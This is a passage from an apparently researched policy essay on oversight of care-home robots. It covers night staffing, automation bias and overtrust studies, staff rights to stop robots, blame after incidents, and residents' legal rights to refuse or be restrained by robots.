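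HHS argued that uniform staffing minimums could force homes to close in rural and tribal areas, where nurses are hard to find. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee dispute the repeal of the rule. Their staff's partisan report, *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), cites a projection that the rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year and promotes a bill that would keep a nurse in every home at all times.

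The repeal of the old staffing minimum affects who could override a robot, although neither the minimum nor its repeal concerned robots. The hourly minimum was a daily average, so a home could have met it with very few staff at night. The requirement for a round-the-clock registered nurse would have made more difference, because every home would have had someone at night who could judge whether a resident held by a stalled robot was in medical danger. Federal rules now allow a home to go 16 hours a day without a registered nurse.

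Unlike Japanese homes using the 3:0.9 exception, American homes also don't have to run a trial before they replace staff with technology. The nearest federal equivalent is the facility assessment, in which a home works out what resources its residents need. According to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, the stronger assessment rules from 2024 survived the repeal. A home that counts robots among its resources could use the assessment to record who supervises them on each shift and what other duties that person has.

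### When savings remove the supervisor

Suppose a care home buys a monitoring system and some delivery robots, and cuts one night carer's post to pay for them. If its safety plan still assigns the night carers to answer alerts and stop a faulty robot, the plan relies partly on someone who no longer works there.

The table uses a queueing model with invented figures to show how much waiting times could change if monitoring let staff skip some visits. The model assumes three night carers, 60 residents, six minutes per visit and calls as frequent as in the earlier example. It leaves out false alerts and stuck robots, both of which would make the waits longer.

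| Night staff and visits | Share of time the carers are busy | Average wait for a resident |
|---|---|---|
| Three carers, no monitoring | 70% | 3 min |
| Three carers, one-fifth fewer visits | 56% | 1 min |
| Two carers, one-fifth fewer visits | 84% | 14 min |
| Two carers, one-third fewer visits | 70% | 6 min |

With the same equipment, the average wait falls to about a minute if the home keeps all three carers, but rises to 14 minutes if it removes one. Even if technology did a third of the work, so that a third fewer carers were each exactly as busy as before, residents would wait almost twice as long, because a smaller team is more likely to have everyone occupied at once. Monitoring would have to remove about 43% of visits for two carers to keep the wait at three minutes.

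When carers appear to have nothing to do, one of them is free to go and stop a robot. A manager who looks only at total hours would miss this, because saving a third of the work seems to justify cutting a third of the staff.

Cutting a post is most dangerous where robots hold or steady residents, because the proposed cut may remove the second carer who would have to get the resident down.

### Whether the savings go back into care

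Supporters of robots reply, with good reason, that many care posts are already empty. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million by fiscal 2040, according to health ministry slides from June 2026. If a home has advertised for a third night carer for a year without success, buying a robot does not replace anyone. It may help the home keep the other two carers, as the findings on turnover suggest. But a lower legal minimum for staffing would also let the home stop advertising for the third.

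Reinvesting saved time in care is also official policy in Japan, where the health ministry's slides from August 2026 describe productivity in care as lighter workloads and time for direct care. Homes are free to use robots this way. They can use Olsen and Goodrich's attention demand to estimate roughly how much staff time to set aside for attending to a robot. A robot that needs a tenth of somebody's time uses a tenth of a post on every shift it runs, so the home should subtract that from the savings before deciding how to use the rest.

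Spending is the easiest thing to check, but it gives only a partial answer. The earlier Japanese analysis found that robots reduced the share of spending that went on wages. Homes might have kept the savings or spent them on better equipment, or the share might have fallen because non-regular staff cost less.

The 2024 rule also required reporting on the share of American nursing homes' Medicaid income spent on paying care and support workers. In November 2026 CMS proposed dropping that requirement, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers, objects that this measure is too narrow because homes can improve care in other ways. The objection is also fair when applied to robots, since money spent on a lifting aid that spares carers' backs would count against a home. LeadingAge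 still wants some financial reporting, partly because some owners divert money from their homes to companies they also control.

Staff hours would be better evidence than money that a home has reinvested its savings. The home could publish the hours actually worked on each shift, before the robots came and a year afterwards, including agency and part-time staff. Observers could time how long carers spend with residents and how long they spend on the robots. The home could also report how many calls took longer than ten minutes to answer, with a separate figure for nights. If night hours held steady, time with residents rose and long waits became rarer, that would be strong evidence of reinvestment. A rise in the number of employees would not be strong evidence, because the Japanese data show that this can easily happen without any extra hours.

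To find out whether the robots were responsible, researchers would have to compare similar homes. They could give robots to one group and hold its night staffing fixed, give robots to another and let managers reduce the rota, and change nothing in a third. Until then, a home can protect itself by keeping its night staffing unchanged for the first year and, after that, cutting a post only if the carers on that shift agree they could still reach every robot in time.

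## Whether staff notice, dare and are permitted to override

Even if a home keeps all its night carers, a faulty robot may go unstopped. Suppose a carer is in the corridor when the delivery robot with the drifting sensor approaches a resident in a reclining chair. The carer has to notice that something is wrong, judge that the robot will not correct itself, and press the button. The remedy depends on which step fails. A louder alarm will not help if the carer has seen the fault but does not press the button because she expects her manager to scold her for holding up lunch.

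### Watching a robot that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why operators in industrial control rooms can fail to notice faults. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, which people do badly. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

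By that standard, nobody can usefully watch a reliable delivery robot through a ten-hour night, even with no other work to do. An hourly paper log would not help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a carer can tick "robot OK" just as inattentively.

Bainbridge's answer is to use automatic alarms for monitoring, but somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. The drifting sensor is a fault of this kind, since the part that should detect trouble has itself gone wrong. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A robot with a worn wheel may steer against the pull and look normal until it can no longer correct its course. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. A delivery robot, for example, could test its sensors before each trip and stay at its base if one gives a doubtful reading.

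Researchers call it complacency when people check a machine less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that this happens when manual tasks compete for people's attention, as they do almost all the time in care work. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. A carer who looks at the resident she is washing instead of a robot that has behaved well 500 times is making a sensible choice, even if the word "complacency" sounds like a criticism. Since she has good reason to look at the resident, telling her to be more vigilant will achieve little.

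Control-room operators saw their process only through gauges, whereas a carer can see a robot bump into a chair or hear a resident shout. In the Barcelona home, a colleague spotted Temi's strange behaviour within minutes. Staff will probably notice most visible misbehaviour if they are nearby, but miss faults that show no sign until someone gets hurt.

### Losing practice

Skills fade when people stop using them. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring an automated plant may now be inexperienced. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and handling it requires more skill than usual.

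A carer who answers a call from a lifting robot also lacks background on what has been happening. She finds a resident halfway to the wheelchair and has a few seconds to understand why. By contrast, operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Monitoring systems could erode carers' knowledge of individual residents. A carer who does rounds learns which residents sleep badly and what each one sounds like when something is wrong. If a screen replaces most of the rounds, the carers who used to do them will keep that knowledge for a while, but new staff may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators.

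The concern that care staff will lose skills by relying on robots is still mostly extrapolated from industry. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found few that raised loss of skill and none that had tested it systematically by following people over time. Guarding against it takes little effort, though. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A care home could have staff deliver one meal a week without the robot and do some transfers with an ordinary hoist.

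Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Night carers who leave a robot on its charger may be doing something similar. Their manager should find out why before ordering them to use it, since they may have noticed something about the robot that she has not.

### Believing the screen

A carer may misjudge a problem even when she is looking at it, because a machine indicates that all is well. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when a monitor shows a resident in bed and she skips the visit. In a commission error, she does something wrong because the system prompted her to, such as giving tablets a second time after a robot's mistaken reminder.

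*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment similar to watching a care home's monitoring screen. Dane Morey and colleagues asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor ten patients remotely and rate their concern about each from 0 to 10. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

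Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, so they presumably worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes accompanying the predictions barely helped, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Most participants were students, and they could not go and look at the patient. A carer can check on a resident in person, but she will do so only if something makes her doubt the screen.

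Qualified staff also follow bad advice. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, showed 210 nurses and physicians in Germany six photographs of chronic wounds, each with an AI recommendation on whether moisture had damaged the skin at the wound's edge. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that any might be. Scores ranged from 0 for rejecting all the wrong advice to 1 for accepting all of it, with "not sure" counting as half. People with certified wound care training averaged 0.29, and people without it averaged 0.46. Participants who thought more highly of the system accepted more of its errors.

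*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 diagnostic decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. A correct AI recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and a wrong one lowered them correspondingly. It was unclear whether the AI had helped overall.

Experience gives some protection against following wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. The effect was smaller in a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points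 among all participants and 9.6 among students.

How much training can reduce automation bias is disputed. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, while the German wound specialists resisted it better than their colleagues. Both findings can be right, because the specialists had trained in wound care and not in the AI's weaknesses. They may also have been more careful to begin with.

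Warnings about AI seem weak. In a laboratory task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images by the colour of their cells, with help from an AI that misled them on one type of image. People who had been warned about AI errors got 32% of those images wrong, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those who worked without the AI. The warning helped more once the AI's help had ended, when warned people got 15% of their answers wrong and unwarned people got 24% wrong. A care home would probably gain more by teaching carers how to tell that a resident is slipping or in pain than by warning them that robots can be unreliable.

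### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

A robot that moves and gives instructions may be harder to contradict than a screen. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot led each of 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room. Sometimes it went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way, and sometimes it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had used to enter.

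All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Carers would not necessarily all do the same. The volunteers were strangers in the building, and the researchers suspect that they treated the robot as an authority. Carers know the exits and are in charge, while visitors and residents are much closer to the volunteers' position. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, has since argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that nobody can assume laboratory findings will hold in a real emergency. The same paper mentions another team's simulated evacuation, in which a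 robot persuaded only about 12% of people to follow it.

In a second experiment, set in an ordinary house, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*) told 40 people they were visiting a friend for lunch. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it supplied. For some participants, the robot had already driven the wrong way and carried out a command incorrectly.

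These participants rated the robot as less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports overall compliance of 89.4%. Asked why they had complied, 26 of the 40 people said in effect that they had followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and others may have thought the same without saying so.

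Salem's participants noticed that the robot was faulty and thought less of it, but still obeyed it. A carer has a professional duty to protect the resident, which should make her much readier to object than a study participant. But some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, and carers could easily see one as an extension of the manager who bought it.

Staff may be less likely to override a robot when other people are around. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who follow a robot into danger may be shifting responsibility onto it, much as bystanders leave a problem to one another. This may partly explain why the colleague in Barcelona radioed for Temi's operator instead of switching the robot off herself. If a home names one supervisor for each robot, it should also make clear that everyone else may stop it, or they may assume that stopping it is the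 supervisor's job.

### What nurses and carers think of robots

Recent studies of care staff mostly measure whether they accept robots. For *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert had 30 nurses try a delivery robot in a Berlin laboratory. The nurses were keen to use it and had little scepticism (median 10.5 on a scale from 4 to 28). They spent about 90 minutes on prepared tasks, so they had little chance to learn how the robot fails.

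Leoste, Lubi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Social Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing Care*, tested a newer version of Temi for two weeks in an Estonian nursing clinic, where it guided visitors, carried small items and patrolled corridors in the evening and at night. Only 5 of the 45 staff completed the questionnaire afterwards. All five considered the robot safe, but their answers are very weak evidence of what the other 40 thought.

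Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. The caregivers generally welcomed robots, especially for deliveries and heavy physical work, but worried about dependability and wanted human oversight. Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) interviewed 12 hospital nursing staff in Germany, who asked for thorough training and clear instructions. None of these studies observed staff responding to a robot that was about to hurt someone.

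In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) asked 239 hospital nurses in a Romanian survey what they would do about AI alerts they disagreed with. They classed about 27% as tending to trust the AI too much, 41% as having balanced trust and 32% as resisting it. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to an intention to override.

The survey also measured psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can question decisions or admit mistakes without suffering for it. The nurses who most wanted to override felt the least safe. Dismissing an alert on a screen is quick and private, so it takes no courage, and a tired nurse in an unhappy team may do it by reflex. Because stopping a robot in a busy corridor is a public act, the survey cannot show whether psychological safety makes carers more willing to do it. It does suggest that a home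 should not count a high number of overrides as proof of good judgement.

### What permission has to include

If a robot is not holding or steadying someone, the home can let anyone in the building stop it at any time without asking first. Asking could take minutes, and the robot may hurt someone within seconds. The home should put this rule in writing and print it on the robot, because an agency carer on her first night will not have read the policy folder.

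A lifting robot needs a different rule because stopping it can be dangerous. The home should write down what to do instead, and only staff who have practised that procedure should run a transfer, even if the transfer has to wait until they are on duty.

Junior and agency staff need explicit protection because they have the most to lose from annoying a manager. Some of the research also leaves them out. Clej and colleagues excluded agency nurses and anyone with less than six months' continuous practice. A home could require its nurses and shift leaders to go and look before they overrule a junior colleague who has stopped a robot. It could put the same requirement in its contract with the agency, so that an agency carer cannot lose her next booking for stopping one.

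Permission to override a robot does little for staff who have never used the stop button. Each staff member should press it on a moving robot, see how far the robot travels before stopping, and learn how to release the button. This takes a few minutes per person and removes the fear of breaking an expensive machine. Regular drills can come later.

Staff also need time to do the robot's job by hand. If the delivery robot is carrying thirty trays and each takes a minute to deliver, a carer who stops it has to spend half an hour delivering them at the busiest time of day. The home can decide in advance that kitchen staff will take over, or that lunch may be late.

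The last condition is that nobody is penalised for a mistaken stop. Suppose a needless stop takes up ten minutes of work, while a collision that injures a resident leads to 50 hours of treatment, paperwork and extra care, quite apart from the pain. With these invented figures, stopping the robot is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a collision is greater than 1 in 300. Most of the stops a carer made under that rule would prove needless, but managers should still want her to follow it. If they count mistaken stops against her, she will wait until she is fairly sure a collision is coming, when it is usually too late to prevent it.

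Managers may object that staff who dislike robots could keep stopping them, and the worry has some basis, since nearly a third of the Romanian nurses resisted AI alerts. But frequent stops may also point to a problem, such as the robot frightening a particular resident or blocking a doorway at handover. Managers can look for such problems first and still deal with a carer who stops the robot out of spite, as they would with someone who kept setting off the fire alarm.

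### Stop-work rules for rigs, factories and hospitals

Other dangerous workplaces already give ordinary workers the power to stop work. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, American regulators required offshore oil and gas operators to authorise everyone on a facility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The person in charge of the task must then halt it in an orderly and safe way. Only a designated person may decide to resume work, and that person must record the decision in writing. The requirement for an orderly halt would suit a robot that is holding a resident.

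A right to stop work does not guarantee that anybody will use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had that right under company policy before the rig exploded. Toyota's factories make using such a right routine. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. This requires a team leader a few steps away, which a care home does not have at night, so the home should let the robot stop as soon as a staff member signals a problem.

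Nurses have sought similar rights over software. California's AB 858, a 2021 bill that did not become law, would have let hospital staff who give direct care override health technology when, in their professional judgement, this was best for the patient. It would also have banned retaliation. The union National Nurses United also demands that employers use AI tools only after they have been proved safe and equitable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*.

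A right to override that depends on professional judgement suits care homes poorly, because most of the people near a robot there are care assistants with no nursing licence. Stopping a robot that is about to run over someone's foot takes no clinical judgement, so a rule for care homes should give cleaners and kitchen workers the right to override too.

Workers in the European Union have some protection. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to let workers act against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when they cannot reach their superior. Employers may not put them at a disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This would cover a lone carer who stops a robot that is about to run into a resident. It is less clear whether it covers a carer who stops a robot because it is behaving oddly, but a home's own policy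 can protect that carer too.

### The Platform Work Directive

A newer European Union law, the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), protects people who override automated decisions as part of their job. It covers companies that organise work through apps and use software to assign jobs, rate workers or suspend their accounts. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, these companies need enough staff to oversee such decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the right to override them. Article 10 also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for carrying out that role.

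Someone supervising a robot in a care home needs something close to this. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it gives them no comparable protection from dismissal.

The Platform Work Directive will rarely help in a care home. It extends to care work, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) notes, but only when a platform organises that work. Suppose an agency carer who finds her shifts through an app stops a robot, the home gives her a bad rating, and the app suspends her account. She could ask for a human to review the suspension, but Article 10 would protect only the reviewer who reinstated her, not the carer for stopping the robot.

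Most workers cannot yet rely on the directive in national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it, and by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. A care home can copy the wording of Article 10 into its contracts and robot policy now, without waiting for national law.

### Who takes the blame

Giving a carer the power to stop a robot also makes it easier to blame her when she does not. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

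Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised operator error. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that height suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes, but in conditions much like those Bainbridge had described decades earlier.

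The night rota may name a carer as the robot's supervisor. If the robot injures a resident while that carer is behind a closed door, whoever writes the incident report can truthfully say that the supervisor failed to stop it. The maker can point to the working emergency stop and the manager to the rota, and nobody has to explain why the robot's sensor drifted or why the home ran the robot with only one carer on the floor.

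Elish does not argue that operators are never at fault. A carer who watches a robot push against a resident's leg and walks on is at fault. To distinguish her from a carer who could not have prevented the harm, an investigation should establish when the robot began to malfunction, when the carer could first have known, where she was and what she was doing. In the earlier example, a carer three metres from the delivery robot could not have prevented the collision, however attentive she was.

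The home can agree to this procedure before anything goes wrong, and record the name of the manager who decided that the robot could run on that shift. Staff who expect a fair investigation have less reason to hide near misses. If staff expect to be blamed, their safest course is to refuse the supervisor's role, which may be the right decision when the oversight would only be nominal.

### Whether a right to override can do harm

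In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies make flawed or controversial systems appear safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject and can blame the overseer for the results.

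He would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

The experiments on AI advice support Green's first point. If nurses and radiologists follow wrong recommendations this often, a home cannot make an unreliable fall monitor safe by telling carers to use their judgement. His second point also fits care homes. A manager who would never let an unsupervised robot drive past residents at night may allow it once someone is named as its supervisor, although the risk to residents is the same.

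However, Green writes mainly about algorithms that advise officials, for example on whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. To override such advice well, an official has to predict better than the algorithm, and she may not learn for years whether she was right. A carer can see a robot pressing against somebody's leg, and people are much more likely to be good at spotting and stopping this kind of error, provided they are close enough and know how to stop the robot.

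Homes also have a strong practical reason to keep a human able to intervene. No designer can foresee every fault, and carers notice things the robot has no sensor for, such as a resident's fear of it. Removing the stop button because people often press it too late would leave residents unprotected when the robot's own safeguards fail. Green's argument allows a home to keep the button, but the home must not rely on it until it has evidence that somebody would press it in time.

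A home could treat staff intervention as a backup, as European machinery law treats emergency stops, and ask whether it would still run the robot on a given shift if nobody intervened. It may well decide that it would run a slow laundry robot with soft bumpers and two independent sensors, and an alert carer makes that robot safer still. It would not run a robot that steadies residents on the edge of the bed on those terms, so it would need to show, with the carers who work that shift, that one of them will be at the bedside and ready to take over. If it cannot show that at night, the robot should work only by day.

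## The resident's right to refuse or stop a robot

A resident is often closer to a care robot than any member of staff, and the robot may be working on her body or in her bedroom. She may not want it at all, or she may accept it and then want it to stop halfway through a task. The robot may also restrict her movement, for example by blocking a doorway she wants to go through. The law treats these situations differently, so a consent form signed at admission cannot deal with all of them.

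### Refusing a robot altogether

In England and Wales, an adult with decision-making capacity can refuse care that everyone around her thinks she needs. *Mental capacity*, a College of Policing guide for police officers, sets out the main principles of the Mental Capacity Act, which apply equally to carers. Staff must assume that a person has capacity unless there is proof that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they cannot treat her as incapable just because her decision is unwise. A resident with capacity can therefore refuse a lifting robot because she finds it creepy, even if the home's risk assessment favours the robot. If she lacks capacity, staff must act in her best interests.

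The federal rules in eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* give American nursing home residents the right to refuse or discontinue treatment. Residents also have a right to know in advance what care they will get, its risks and alternatives, and the "type of care giver or professional" who will provide it. The drafters presumably had nurses and therapists in mind, but a home would find it hard to defend sending a robot to do an aide's work without telling the resident. Residents can also refuse to take part in experimental research, which would cover some robot trials. The rules apply to nursing homes in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes but not to assisted living, which the states regulate.

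Both sets of rules fit a robot that washes or lifts someone much better than one that drives down a corridor. A resident can refuse to let a robot lift her, but she probably cannot ban the home's laundry robot. American homes must still make reasonable accommodations for residents' preferences unless doing so would endanger someone. A resident who is frightened of a delivery robot could use that rule to ask for a person to bring her meals.

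Residents also differ on how a robot should enter their bedrooms. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed residents, staff, relatives and bystanders about a planned robot that would fetch nursing home residents for therapy. One resident was content for it to knock and come in, and another wanted it to ask permission first. A third did not want to deal with it every day. A home would do better to ask each resident about each task than to ask once whether they accept robots.

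### Capacity for one decision at a time

Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. The UK Supreme Court summarised the legal test in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A person who cannot do this lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

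A woman with dementia who cannot manage her money may still be able to decide whether a robot should bring her tea. Deciding whether to use a lifting robot is harder, because she would need to understand that it will hold her whole weight, that it might stall while she is in the air, and what will happen if she refuses. She may be able to understand this in the morning but not in the evening.

Staff can help a resident decide whether to accept a robot by showing her the robot lifting a dummy, letting her press the stop button and asking her again the next day. This requires time from someone who knows her, so a short-staffed home may be tempted to write "lacks capacity" in her file once and apply it to every machine it buys.

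American rules depend more on whether a state court has declared the resident incompetent. If it has, her rights pass to a representative, but only as far as the court judged necessary. Otherwise she keeps every right she has not delegated. A son who handles his father's bills cannot, on that basis alone, agree to a robot on his father's behalf. Even a court-appointed representative must consider the resident's wishes.

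### Refusal without words

Some residents with dementia cannot press a button or give a reason. They turn their heads away, clamp their mouths shut, cry out or push the robot. Staff should treat any of these as a refusal, at least for the moment.

British law has recently given more weight to such behaviour, though in a different context. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving people of their liberty without a proper legal procedure. Under the 2014 Cheshire West ruling, care home residents who lacked capacity to decide where to live counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were content. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2026, holding that a person without legal capacity may still give or withhold "valid consent" to her confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements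 to know and communicate whether she is happy with them.

The judges acknowledged that some people communicate through sounds or gestures. The passages quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) say that nobody should infer that a person consents when there is serious doubt about her feelings. Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026* (2026), a guide for care providers, lists signs that a resident may object to living in a home, such as repeated attempts to leave, and warns that compliance alone is not consent. This warning matters even more with robots, because volunteers in the experiments described earlier followed robots they had just seen go wrong.

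However, the ruling is about confinement. The regulator for England states in *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that the new definition of valid consent does not apply to care and treatment. If a resident who lacks capacity smiles at a lifting robot, she has not legally consented to a lift. Her smile is evidence of what she wants, but staff still have to decide whether the lift is in her best interests.

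Pushing the robot away may have a more direct legal effect. Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer restrains someone if she uses or threatens force to do something that the person resists. If a robot keeps pressing a sponge against a resident who is pushing it away, the washing is arguably restraint, and the home would have to justify it as such.

Designers can build robots that residents can refuse by pushing them away. Nyam, an experimental feeding robot, holds its spoon with a magnet, so the spoon comes off in a collision, and its arm stops if it meets too much force (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026). These are safety features, but they could also let someone refuse a mouthful without speaking. A home should ask the maker how hard a person has to push, because a limit that suits a healthy adult may be too high for a resident with weak arms.

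Some people with dementia resist washing whoever does it, and they would get sore skin if every push were accepted as a final refusal. A push should stop the robot and bring a carer, who can find out whether the resident is cold, in pain or afraid of the machine. One therapist told Zhong and Schmiedel that staff always try at least twice to persuade residents to come to therapy. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise when another two sentences of persuasion might help.

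### Stopping a robot halfway through a task

A resident who has agreed to a robot's help can still stop it partway through. The American right to discontinue treatment covers this directly, and in England a resident with capacity can withdraw her consent at any time. A companion robot should therefore stop talking when she tells it to, and a feeding robot should take the spoon away.

If a robot is holding a resident, stopping immediately may injure her, so the robot should end the lift as soon as it safely can. If she changes her mind while still over the bed, the robot should lower her back onto it. Staff should explain this before the first lift, so that she does not think the robot is ignoring her. She also needs a stop control that she can physically use. For example, a button on the right is no use to someone whose right arm is paralysed after a stroke.

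### When the robot stops the resident

Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also counts restricting someone's liberty of movement as restraint, whether or not they resist. Examples in the Act's official notes include fastening a seat belt and pulling someone away from a road. The Act protects a carer who restrains a person lacking capacity only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to that person. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is.

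If staff put a robot in a doorway to keep a resident in, that would meet this definition even if she turned back without protest. The section covers only acts intended to restrain, so a delivery robot that broke down in the doorway would not count. It also covers only harm to the resident herself, so a home could not use it to justify blocking her to keep her out of other people's rooms.

In the United States, residents have a right to be free from physical restraints that a home imposes for discipline or convenience and that their medical symptoms do not require. A separate rule, eCFR's *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation*, bans involuntary seclusion. The ban on restraint for convenience matters most when few staff are on duty. If a robot turns residents back because the only carer on the floor is busy, the home will struggle to show that their medical symptoms required this.

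Repeatedly blocking a resident in Britain could also amount to a deprivation of liberty. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) note that the Supreme Court considered locked care home doors a fairly limited restriction when they stop people who cannot look after themselves from wandering into the street, but thought that overruling someone's objections, especially by force, was likely to be a clear sign of confinement. On that reasoning, using a robot to turn back a protesting resident every evening is more serious than locking a door she never tries to open.

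Care homes in England and Wales must still seek authorisation when they have reason to believe they are depriving someone of her liberty. Social Work Today (2026) reports advice to keep making referrals if it is unclear whether she objects or if her wishes fluctuate. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that intervened in the case, fear that the ruling "removes safeguards that history shows us are vital for disabled people" (quoted in UK Parliament, 2026). Their concern applies to robots too, because a resident who has given up objecting to a machine may look content with it.

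### The dispute over "authoritarian robotics"

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, British researchers in robot ethics, warned in 2012 of a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Few people would object to a robot that turns off a forgotten cooker. But letting robots prevent danger could easily lead to letting them hold back someone who is about to climb on a chair, and then to letting them stop adults from taking other risks they are entitled to take.

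Others see a case for intervening. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, considers a robot that keeps its user from leaving a building for her own safety. Li argues that if the user can no longer make safe decisions, leaving this one to the robot may enhance her autonomy, though it may also take away a free choice. There is also a practical reason to intervene, since a confused resident who walks out on a winter night may die, and carers already stop people from walking out like this. Technology might also reduce restraint, as it seems to have done in the Japanese homes that added monitoring robots.

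But those robots mostly alerted staff when somebody was moving, and staff decided what to do. A robot can provide much of the same protection without blocking anyone. It can call a carer, ask the resident where she is going and keep her company on the way, which may delay her for the few minutes the carer needs. If it blocks her instead, she may fall while trying to push past. It also cannot tell whether she is confused, looking for the toilet or getting away from a fire.

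An unattended robot should therefore not block or hold a resident to control where she goes. The legal test supports this limit, because it requires someone to reasonably believe that restraint is necessary and proportionate. A manager who programs a robot months earlier can hardly make that judgement about a particular resident on a particular night. The limit will frustrate homes most at night, when they have the fewest staff to send after her. If a stairwell is so dangerous that the home cannot wait for a carer, the stairwell needs a properly assessed door or gate.

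Poor design can also restrain people. A carer in Suzhou told Li about a toileting robot that worked only if people lay motionless in a set posture. It restrained them in many ways and chafed their skin, and staff ended up doing the job themselves.

### When resident, carer and relative disagree

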